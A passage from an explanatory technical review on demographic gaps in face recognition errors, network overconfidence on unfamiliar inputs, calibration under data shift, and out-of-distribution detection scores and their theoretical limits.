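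Women might get more false matches because their faces resemble each other more than men's do. The review tested this by taking one photograph of each person and grouping the embeddings step by step, joining the closest ones first. Women's embeddings joined at smaller distances than men's. This difference was largest among African Americans, who also had the largest gap in false matches between women and men.

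The review's conclusion that women's faces are inherently more similar goes further than its experiment supports. The experiment measured distances between embeddings from a network trained mostly on men, and poor training could place women's embeddings close together even if their faces were no more alike than men's. However, women's impostor scores also stayed closer to their genuine scores after balanced training, which makes it more plausible that the cause is real resemblance or something else besides the number of women in the training data.

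The size of a gap also depends on which people the testers compare. In the NIST chart described earlier, pairs of young men from Ghana falsely matched about 15 times as often as pairs from Poland (1 in 1,550 against 1 in 24,000).

Suppose testers instead compare each man with random members of a gallery that is 90 percent Polish and 10 percent Ghanaian. Nine out of ten comparisons for a Ghanaian man are with Polish men, and those comparisons almost never produce a false match. His average FMR falls to about 1 in 15,000, even though the algorithm is the same. A Polish man's average is about 1 in 27,000, so the ratio is only 1.7.

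Comparisons within a group better test whether the network can tell the group's members apart, but they are fair only if the groups are equally broad. If the people labelled "Asian" in a test come mostly from one country while those labelled "Caucasian" come from three continents, the Asian pairs will probably look more alike. That could produce a gap in accuracy even with ideal training data.

Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* that the apparent effect of skin tone depended on how they paired the faces. When both people in a pair had the same skin type, darker skin was only slightly associated with false matches. The association was stronger when the researchers also paired people across different features, such as one person with dark skin and another with a particular eyelid shape. Many of those pairs would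 still have been of two people from the same racial group.

### What a "balanced" training set can hide

Equal numbers of people do not guarantee equally useful training data. Wang and Deng sorted celebrities into four groups using each person's recorded nationality and commercial software that estimates race from a photograph. Gwilliam and colleagues point out that some of the resulting labels do not match how people identify themselves. One group may also be more varied than another, or its photographs may come from different sources.

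*Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that training photographs with the same ethnic label do not all help the network equally. It proposes replacing yes-or-no labels with a continuous scale and balancing the data on that scale. Otherwise, a collection could fill its quota for a group with people who look much alike, and the network would learn little about the rest of the group.

Yucer and colleagues showed that accuracy can vary widely among people who share one of the usual labels. They had an annotator record skin type, eyelid shape, nose width, lip size and hair for the people in RFW, then measured accuracy for each common combination of features. With a network trained on the unbalanced VGGFace2 collection, accuracy was highest, at 96.5 percent, for people with light skin, straight hair, a narrow nose, small lips and no eyelid fold of the kind common in East Asia. It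 was lowest, at 78.9 percent, for people with dark skin, wavy hair, a wide nose and full lips, though this figure is less certain because the group made up only 0.32 percent of the test set. Another dark-skinned combination, with curly hair, a wide nose and small lips, reached 92.2 percent.

They also tested a network trained on the racially balanced collection. It did better on almost every feature, but the spread in accuracy between features shrank only from 2.4 to 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points for people with the East Asian eyelid fold and by 3.9 points for people without it. The balanced network also had a different design, a different loss function and more than three times as many people in its training set, so we can't attribute these changes to balance alone.

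The number of photographs per person also matters. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people from each group and ten photographs of each person, then added 12,500 photographs to one group. They added either five more photographs of each person already in the group or ten photographs each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of the same people almost always raised accuracy more than adding new people. Extra photographs of Caucasian people raised accuracy on African faces by nearly as much as on Caucasian faces.

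## Why do networks give confident answers to unfamiliar inputs?

Gaps in the training data would do less harm if a network's output showed when an input was unfamiliar, because the operator could then pass the case to a person. Most machine learning models in practical use can't output "I don't know", according to the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026). Much of the research on this problem concerns classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of classes such as cat, dog and lorry. A face recogniser is trained as a classifier but identifies faces by comparing embeddings, so only some of the explanations from this research apply to it.

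### Softmax has no option for "none of these"

A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, which can be any number. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If class *k* has the score z_k, its share is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

People usually read the largest share as the network's confidence. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the first class gets 67 percent. Multiplying all three scores by five gives 10, 5 and 0, and the first class now gets 99 percent, although the image and the ranking of the classes haven't changed. Training tends to enlarge the scores in this way, because once a network classifies its training images correctly, larger scores lower the loss further.

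Softmax also uses only the gaps between scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same shares as 2, 1 and 0. A network that has learned only cats, dogs and lorries may give a photograph of a teapot low scores for all three, but the shares must still add up to 100 percent.

The ArcFace loss uses the same formula during training, with each cosine multiplied by 64. Suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with one person's centre and 0.20 with another's. Both are poor matches, at angles of about 73 and 78 degrees, but if the choice is between these two people, the formula gives the first 99.8 percent. This percentage is computed only during training, so the operator of a face recogniser never sees it.

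### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that the problem goes beyond softmax in networks built with ReLUs, a common type. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For all inputs that set the same units to zero, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each class score is a linear function of the input. Because the network has finitely many units, there are finitely many patterns of zero and nonzero units, and these divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own linear formula.

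Now take an image *x* and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. The scaled images lie on a straight line through the space of inputs. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it, so the path can't leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one and stay there. In that region the score of class *k* is

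$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where v_k and a_k are fixed numbers for that class and region. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls away from the others in proportion to α, while the constants a_k stay the same. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the confidence approaches 1.

For example, suppose one class's score minus another's is 0.1α − 1. At α = 1, the first class has the lower score and gets 29 percent of the two classes' combined probability. Its share rises to 73 percent at α = 20 and 99.99 percent at α = 100.

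The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v_k within a region, because if two did, the gap between their scores would stop growing. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The result holds for almost any direction, except those where two classes tie exactly. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't help, because the confidence still approaches 1, only farther out. Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, become less confident far from the training data. Each unit in such a network responds less the farther an input is from a stored example, so every class ends up with nearly the same probability.

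Real images can't go arbitrarily far because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly show that a network will be overconfident about any photograph. To test the effect of this limit, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until the network was 99.9 percent confident. The typical factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour images. After the researchers cut the pixel values back to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95 percent confident about at least 98.7 percent of the images.

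Ordinary unfamiliar pictures gave less extreme results. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95 percent on new pictures of those kinds and 80 percent on photographs of house numbers. If it had divided its confidence equally among the ten kinds, each would have received 10 percent. Someone who saw only the 80 percent figure would probably have trusted the answer.

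### How this applies to face recognition

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a face recogniser's similarity score, because the score is a cosine and can't grow beyond 1. A face recogniser can also report no match, which it does when a face scores below the threshold against everyone in the gallery.

A face recogniser's "no match" answer is reliable only if the network's numerical representation of an unfamiliar face, called an embedding, is far from those of other people's faces. When embeddings of different people are too close together, the recogniser produces false matches that look like any other match, which are its equivalent of confident wrong answers. Changing the formula that turns scores into confidence wouldn't fix this, because the embeddings would still be too close together.

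### Networks mostly notice what is missing

The features a network computes before its final score might still show that an input is unfamiliar. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs mainly through the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network mainly learns features that help it sort the training images, so a new kind of object tends to activate fewer of them than a familiar one, which lowers the network's highest raw score.

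In one experiment, researchers trained a network on six of the ten classes in a standard image collection, then showed it images from all ten. Images of the familiar classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images of the other four classes strongly activated about six. In another experiment, they trained a network on eight kinds of object and tested it on 857 images of seven other kinds. They blurred the objects in the familiar pictures to find out which features depended on the object rather than the background. For the unfamiliar pictures, features that normally respond to a familiar object accounted for virtually all the variation in the network's highest raw score. In the picture with the lowest score, the weaker response of these features accounted for about 6.2 of the total drop of 7.5 in that score.

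The hypothesis also predicts false alarms, because hiding a familiar object removes its familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer measured the chance that a familiar image gets a higher top score than an unfamiliar one, where guessing gives 0.5. The chance was 0.67 for sharp pictures and fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing, when they blurred the familiar objects.

Their results also show that softmax hides some of the signs that an input is unfamiliar, but that much of the weakness was already in the features. Over five tests, the highest raw score beat the highest softmax share by only 0.005 to 0.033 on the same measure.

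Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. A cat raised with vertical lines played with a rod held vertically but ignored the same rod held horizontally.

The hypothesis predicts that a network will often treat an unfamiliar kind of face as familiar. A face with a rare condition usually still has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, which should activate many of the same features as other faces. A burn scar may add a pattern that no feature measures, and so barely change the network's activations. A face without a nose should be easier to flag because something familiar is missing, but so should an ordinary face behind a surgical mask. Images of people with Down syndrome received almost the same quality scores as images of celebrities, which fits this prediction. However, Dietterich and Guyer tested networks that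 classify objects, so the prediction about faces remains an inference.

Other research on classifiers suggests that the most misleading unfamiliar inputs are those that resemble the training data. In *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024), unfamiliar pictures were harder to detect when the researchers shrank them whole than when they cropped them, which breaks up the overall shape. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new categories so similar to the training categories that a network confuses them with high confidence. The digit network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 82 percent on handwritten letters, 65 percent on pictures of clothing and 46 percent on noise. A face of a new kind resembles other faces far more than a shirt resembles a digit, so it may be especially likely to mislead a network.

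More varied training also helps a network tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. When Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on 80 extra classes alongside the ten it had to recognise, the chance that it ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one rose from 0.76 to 0.89. None of the unfamiliar classes in the test were among the extra 80.

### When strange inputs make a network more cautious

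Confidence can fall as inputs become less familiar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that outputs often drift towards a constant, which is close to the best answer the network could give if it had to ignore the input. For a classifier, that means giving each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so with ten equally common classes each would get 10 percent.

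Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on changed data such as sketches, blurred faces and skin photographs from another country. To measure how much the changed data differed from the training data, they trained a simple model to tell the two apart. The better this model did, the closer the networks' outputs tended to be to the constant.

Their explanation is that each layer responds strongly only to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input fits these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. The biases alone produce something close to the cautious constant.

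This is consistent with the theorem about ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues made the input ever larger, so that it eventually outweighs the biases. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the input's pattern while keeping it a valid image, which can make the signal weaker than the biases. The drift can also be far from complete, as with 80 percent confidence on house numbers.

A cautious output is of little use if the system has no cautious action to take. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues scored networks 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An ordinary classifier always chose the class with the highest probability, so it never abstained, however strange the images. A second network learned to predict the points for each option, and it abstained more often as the images became stranger. With ten classes, always choosing the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 ×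 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the network's constant prediction, which ignores the image, favoured abstaining.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, including one with faces. They trained a network to estimate a person's age from a photograph. As they blurred the photographs, its estimates moved towards the constant, but when they added speckled noise instead, the estimates rose and moved away from it. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A scar or a skin condition might have the same effect if it resembles something the network already measures.

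Drifting towards a constant output would be cautious in a classifier, but it could cause false matches in a face recogniser. Suppose photographs of several strangers all produce a weak signal, so the same biases make up a large part of each embedding. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 hides how weak the signal was, and the shared part raises the strangers' similarity scores, as in the invented example of crowding. However, Kang and colleagues did not test embeddings, and an unfamiliar kind of face may be too similar to other faces to cause much drift.

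### Why calibration can fail on new data

A developer can calibrate a network's confidence after training. The simplest common method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by one number, the temperature. In the softmax example, a temperature of 5 would turn scores of 10, 5 and 0 back into 2, 1 and 0 and reduce the confidence from 99 to 67 percent. The developer chooses the temperature that works best on a set of images with known answers. This temperature corrects the average overconfidence on those images, but other kinds of images may need a different one.

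In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on pictures distorted in 80 ways (16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each). They also tested a network that predicts clicks on adverts, using data with randomly altered entries. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence. If a network is 90 percent confident about a group of answers and 70 percent of them are right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. The table gives the median error across the changes to the data and, in brackets, the level that the worst quarter of changes exceeded.

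| Task | Plain network | With temperature scaling | Average of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, ten classes | 12.7 (28.8) | 4.9 (18.0) | 3.7 (11.0) |
| Larger images, 1,000 classes | 10.2 (16.4) | 7.2 (12.9) | 3.2 (5.3) |
| Advert clicks | 9.7 (13.5) | 11.3 (14.9) | 10.0 (14.1) |

For images, temperature scaling improved calibration but left large errors under the stronger distortions. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked better. For predicting advert clicks, temperature scaling made calibration worse than it was with no adjustment.

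Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image classifier designs were underconfident on familiar images, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. A network's confidence usually rises relative to its accuracy when the images change, and this partly cancelled out the underconfidence. On a new set of photographs of the same classes, the calibration error of the recent networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

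Correcting the underconfidence on familiar images can remove this accidental protection. For EVA, one of the recent networks, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 1.8 percentage points at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 3.4 at the strongest. So not every modern network is overconfident, and recalibrating one on familiar data is not always safe. Hekler and colleagues found that their results for web photographs did not carry over well to medical images, so they may not carry over to faces either.

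In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied changes closer to the problem of under-represented faces. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as a new medical scanner, a new location, or varieties of a known class that were missing from training. Networks that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. For single networks, the most effective correction was to include a few unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, when calibrating. Methods that improved calibration on changed data often worsened it on familiar data, so a developer who checks only familiar faces might reject a method that works better on unfamiliar ones.

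*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling had the same weakness in tests on satellite images. A temperature chosen on clean images can't correct for changes that were absent from them. The networks' embeddings contained signs of the change that the softmax confidence didn't reflect, but it is still unclear whether those signs can be used to improve the confidence.

A face recogniser that converts similarity scores into probabilities has the same problem. In the invented scores, impostor pairs average 0 for familiar faces and 0.10 for crowded faces. If half of all pairs are genuine, a pair of familiar faces that scores 0.25 has a 97.5 percent chance of showing the same person, while a pair of crowded faces with the same score has only a 13 percent chance. A system calibrated on familiar faces would report 97.5 percent for both.

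The error is largest for scores near the threshold. At a score of 0.40, the chance is above 99.9 percent for both kinds of face. To correct the conversion at lower scores, a developer would need many pairs of the crowded kind with known answers.

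## How can a network detect an input unlike its training data?

A system could flag unfamiliar inputs for a person to check, instead of correcting its probabilities for each unfamiliar kind of face. Most detectors built for this need no examples of the unfamiliar kind. A detector computes a detection score for each input and flags the input as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the score falls below a cut-off.

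Researchers have proposed many detection scores, nearly all for classifiers. The best ones now make few mistakes on pictures that look nothing like the training data, but they miss a large share of the unfamiliar pictures that resemble it, a group that includes unfamiliar human faces.

### Measuring a detector

The most common measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher detection score than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If three familiar pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the familiar picture scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

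The AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but a working detector needs one. The false positive rate at 95 percent detection, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its cut-off is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. Some researchers instead define it as the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when its cut-off is set to flag 95 percent of unfamiliar ones, as in Raina and Schmah (2025), *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*.

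Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs are of an unfamiliar kind and that the FPR95, in the first sense, is 60 percent. The detector then flags 40 of those 100 photographs and misses the other 60. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so more than nine in ten of the flagged photographs are familiar.

### Scores from the classifying layer

The simplest detection score is the largest softmax share, max p_k, which ignores the overall level of the raw scores. The energy score keeps that level. For raw scores z_k it is

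$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The logarithm of the sum is close to the largest raw score, so the energy is strongly negative when at least one class has a high score. Unfamiliar inputs tend to have lower raw scores and therefore higher energy, so a detector flags inputs whose energy is above a cut-off. Three invented sets of scores show how energy differs from softmax.

| Raw scores | Largest softmax share | Energy |
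|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 94% | −5.1 |
| 11, 8, 7 | 94% | −11.1 |
| 10.4, 10.4, 7 | 49% | −11.1 |

Each score in the second row is 6 higher than the matching score in the first, so softmax gives both inputs the same confidence, but an energy cut-off of −8 flags only the first. The third input fits two classes equally well, as a picture containing both a cat and a dog might. Nothing about it is unfamiliar, and the energy cut-off doesn't flag it, but a detector that uses softmax confidence probably would.

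Neither score suits a face recogniser well, because nearly everyone who uses it was not one of the people it was trained to classify. A stranger's embedding usually lies far from every centre in the classifying layer, even if the face and the photograph resemble the training data. A developer who kept that layer to detect unfamiliar inputs would probably flag most strangers.

### Distance in feature space

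A detector can instead use the features from the layer before the class scores, which in a face recogniser are the embedding. If an input's features lie far from those of the training data, the detector flags it. The Mahalanobis distance measures this relative to how much the features normally vary:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here e(x) is the input's list of features, μ_c is the average for class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 4 units in one direction and 0.5 in another. An input 4 units from the centre in the first direction is one standard deviation away, while an input 2 units from the centre in the second direction is four standard deviations away. Before the minus sign, the formula gives 1 for the first input and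 16 for the second, so the second counts as much less familiar, although it is closer to the centre in straight-line distance.

The Mahalanobis distance works best if each class forms a single oval cloud. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't need that assumption. It is the distance to the *k*-th closest training example, again with a minus sign:

$$s(x) = -\lVert e(x)-e(x_{(k)})\rVert$$

With *k* = 10, for example, an input counts as familiar if at least ten training examples lie close to it. To compute this, the developer has to keep the features of the training data, which may not be acceptable when they come from people's faces. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called ClaFR that needs only the weights of the classifying layer. It finds the main directions in those weights and measures how much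 of an input's feature list lies along them, which tends to be less for unfamiliar inputs.

### Disagreement among networks

Several networks trained on the same data usually agree on familiar inputs, but nothing in training makes them agree elsewhere. A developer can train a group of networks separately, which is called an ensemble. A cheaper method is to run one network several times with dropout, which switches off a different random selection of its units each time. If the *m*-th of *M* runs gives the class probabilities p_m, the disagreement is

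$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

*H* is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. The first term, the entropy of the average prediction, represents total uncertainty. The second, the average entropy of the separate predictions, represents aleatoric uncertainty. Their difference, the mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty.

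If two networks both give 50 percent to cat and 50 percent to dog, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each separate prediction. The disagreement is the difference between these entropies, which is zero, as it should be for a picture too blurred to identify. If one network gives 99 percent to cat and the other gives 99 percent to dog, the average is still 50–50, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits.

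Raina and Schmah tested this with Bayesian neural networks, which have a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one. They drew 500 networks from these ranges and averaged their predictions. With only 500 handwritten digits for training, the entropy of an ordinary network's softmax output barely separated new digits from pictures of clothing (an AUROC of 0.52). The Bayesian networks' disagreement score reached 0.82, and the entropy of their average prediction reached 0.83. With 5,000 digits, the ordinary network reached 0.79 and both Bayesian scores reached 0.94.

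The result was different for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. With 5,000 training pictures, disagreement separated CIFAR-10 pictures from pictures of textures with an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.96 for the ordinary network's softmax entropy and 0.97 for the entropy of the networks' average prediction. The networks had all started from the same pre-trained weights, so they may have been too similar to disagree much. Detection by disagreement therefore depends on how the networks came to differ, and adding more networks may not help if they all share the same gap.

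### Training on example outliers

Another approach, outlier exposure, adds unfamiliar examples to the training data and trains the network to be unsure about them. The loss becomes

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\,\ell(f(x'),u)$$

The first term is the usual average loss on familiar examples with correct labels *y*. The second is the average loss on the outliers, whose target *u* gives every class equal probability. α sets how much the outliers count.

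Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, using pictures of other objects as outliers. It became better at detecting most of the unfamiliar collections in their test, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. Its accuracy also fell by more than 10 percent on altered or differently sourced pictures of the familiar classes. Training a network to be unsure about unusual pictures seems to make it worse at handling harmless changes.

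Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, since they are more like porcupines. For face recognition, the examples in the extra class would have to resemble the unfamiliar faces the system will later encounter. A developer with enough photographs of such faces could use them to train the recogniser itself, which would usually help the people in them more.

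### Likelihood under a generative model

The methods so far start from a network that sorts inputs into classes. A generative model instead learns what the training data look like, and some types can compute a likelihood p(x), the probability density they assign to an image *x*. Flagging images with a low likelihood seems natural.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that likelihood can fail completely as a test for unfamiliar inputs. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39, so the model assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the kinds of picture it was trained on. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the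 average gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about 2 to the power 3,300 in density.

Glow also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces after training on the celebrity photographs in CelebA. But a model trained on house numbers didn't assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures than to house numbers, so the effect runs in one direction. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the gap to the average and spread of the pixel values and the shape of the density the model learned. Images with little variation can fall where that density is highest.

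One reply is that a high density doesn't make an input typical. A normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all random draws from it lie about 55 units away. A point at the centre would therefore be very unusual. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) propose flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. Their test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

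Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) give a related explanation in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. A region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough, which is why a model that assigns such high likelihood to images of house numbers never generates one. They estimate how many directions an image can vary in without leaving such a region. Combining this estimate with the likelihood matched or beat the best earlier results for the same models.

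Li and colleagues are not convinced by typicality, because it depends on what the tester measures. The centre of the normal distribution is highly atypical when judged by distance from the centre, but looks typical when judged by the average of its 3,072 coordinates, since that average is close to zero for nearly every random draw.

They also object that the likelihood p(x) measures only how likely an input is under the familiar source, while whether the input is OOD also depends on how likely it is under the unfamiliar one. In their example, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although 2 is far more likely than −2 to come from the unfamiliar source. Its AUROC is 0.855. Treating larger values as less familiar gives 0.921,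 but a developer who had only the familiar values couldn't know to do that.

### Results on distant and similar inputs

Most recent tests use OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks that divides unfamiliar image collections into near and far ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists these collections. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the far collections are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The near ones are CIFAR-100, which has 100 other kinds of object in the same style, and a second collection of small pictures of objects.

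The table gives results from Wang and colleagues for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with both measures in percent.

| Detection score | CIFAR-100 (near), AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | House numbers (far), AUROC | House numbers, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 91.5 | 45.0 | 95.6 | 15.2 |
| Energy | 92.4 | 39.6 | 97.9 | 12.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 56.9 | 93.6 | 95.8 | 48.5 |
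| Nearest neighbour | 92.9 | 41.1 | 98.3 | 12.4 |
| ClaFR | 93.6 | 40.0 | 99.0 | 7.0 |

Apart from the Mahalanobis distance, the scores wrongly accepted 7 to 15 percent of the house numbers as familiar, but 40 to 45 percent of the CIFAR-100 pictures. How close the inputs were to the training data mattered much more than which of these four scores was used. Energy beat softmax, as the worked example suggests, but only slightly.

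Detecting unfamiliar inputs gets harder when the network has more classes to tell apart. When the datasets were swapped, so that CIFAR-100 was familiar and CIFAR-10 was not, softmax, energy and nearest neighbour all had AUROCs between 72 and 75 percent. They accepted 85 to 88 percent of the unfamiliar pictures as familiar. A face recogniser learns to separate many thousands of people, so it is closer to this case than to one with ten classes, although the number of classes isn't the only difference.

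Larger and more broadly trained networks have nearly solved the easiest cases. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to compare each picture with the names of familiar classes and with other words. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this method detected every handwritten digit in the test. With ImageNet, a collection of 1,000 kinds of object, as the familiar data, it wrongly classified 18 percent of the texture pictures as familiar. It made the same error on 61 percent of the pictures in NINCO, with an AUROC of 84 percent. NINCO's pictures are similar to ImageNet's, but researchers checked them by hand to remove any familiar objects.

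Far inputs aren't always easier to detect than near ones. *AOE* (2026) reports that, using the softmax share, a CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 88.0 percent on near collections and 90.7 percent on far ones, but a CIFAR-100 network did better on near collections (80.3 percent) than on far ones (77.8 percent). A picture that looks strange to a person may still activate the features that a network uses. Average results can also hide a trade-off. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports on a newer score that made large gains on far collections, especially textures, but did consistently worse on SSB-hard, a near collection.

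No single detection method works best in every case. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many detection scores across four datasets and two network designs. For convolutional networks, an older standard design, the best scores on inputs similar to the training data measured how far the top class led the others. Scores based on the arrangement of the features became more competitive as inputs grew less similar to the training data. For vision transformers, a newer design, the best scores mostly measured how much of an input's features lay outside the main directions in the training data.

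This dependence is partly predictable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of how a trained network arranges its features to predict which detectors would suit it. On a type of network they hadn't used to develop the method, their shortlist fell short of the best available detector by 55 to 80 percent less than the strongest single choice did. A developer could use a method like this without any unfamiliar examples, but it can only pick from the available detectors, and even the best of them may be poor on near inputs.

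Tests on near inputs are also easy to get wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a detector for scanned documents with an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the training data included memos, so the detector was right to rate them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A test on faces could go wrong in the same way if the training set included a group assumed to be unfamiliar.

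### Why familiar data alone is not enough

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no score can work in general without assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if some method's error rate gets arbitrarily close to the best possible as it receives more familiar examples, whatever source the unfamiliar inputs come from. So the lack of the right score may not be the only reason for the weak results on near inputs.

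Their first theorem concerns inputs that could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose 10 percent of familiar inputs and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones fall in the same region, where the detector can't tell them apart. If 1 percent of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting everything in the region causes errors on 0.5 percent of inputs, and rejecting everything causes errors on 9.9 percent. If 90 percent are unfamiliar, accepting causes errors on 45 percent and rejecting on only 1 percent. Accepting is therefore better in the first case and rejecting in the second, but no method can make the right choice in both, because the training data contain only familiar inputs and are the same in both cases.

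The second theorem shows that detection can be unlearnable even when the sources never overlap, because a finite set of examples doesn't show where the familiar data end. An unfamiliar source might lie in any gap between the training examples, however small, but familiar data could lie there instead, and the training examples would be exactly the same. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, has similar theorems for the AUROC, so the problem doesn't come from the choice of cut-off.

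The theorems rule out a detector that works for every possible source, but real sources may be much easier to handle. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable under some conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. For the standard type of network they studied, detection of non-overlapping sources is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, since each has a limited number of pixels with a limited number of values. This result is of little practical help, though, because there are far too many possible photographs for any training set to cover.

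*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens earlier negative results by proving that keeping the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs from overlapping isn't enough to make detection learnable, even with no limit on the detector's complexity. The paper also gives a more useful condition, which is that every unfamiliar input lies at least some known distance from all familiar ones. A nearest-neighbour detector with *k* = 1 can then accept any input closer than that distance to a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and as the examples accumulate, it accepts nearly all the familiar ones.

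The guarantee is weaker than the one Fang and colleagues asked for, because nobody can say in advance how many examples the detector will need. Garov and Chaudhuri can give that number only if the familiar data also fit within a region of known size.

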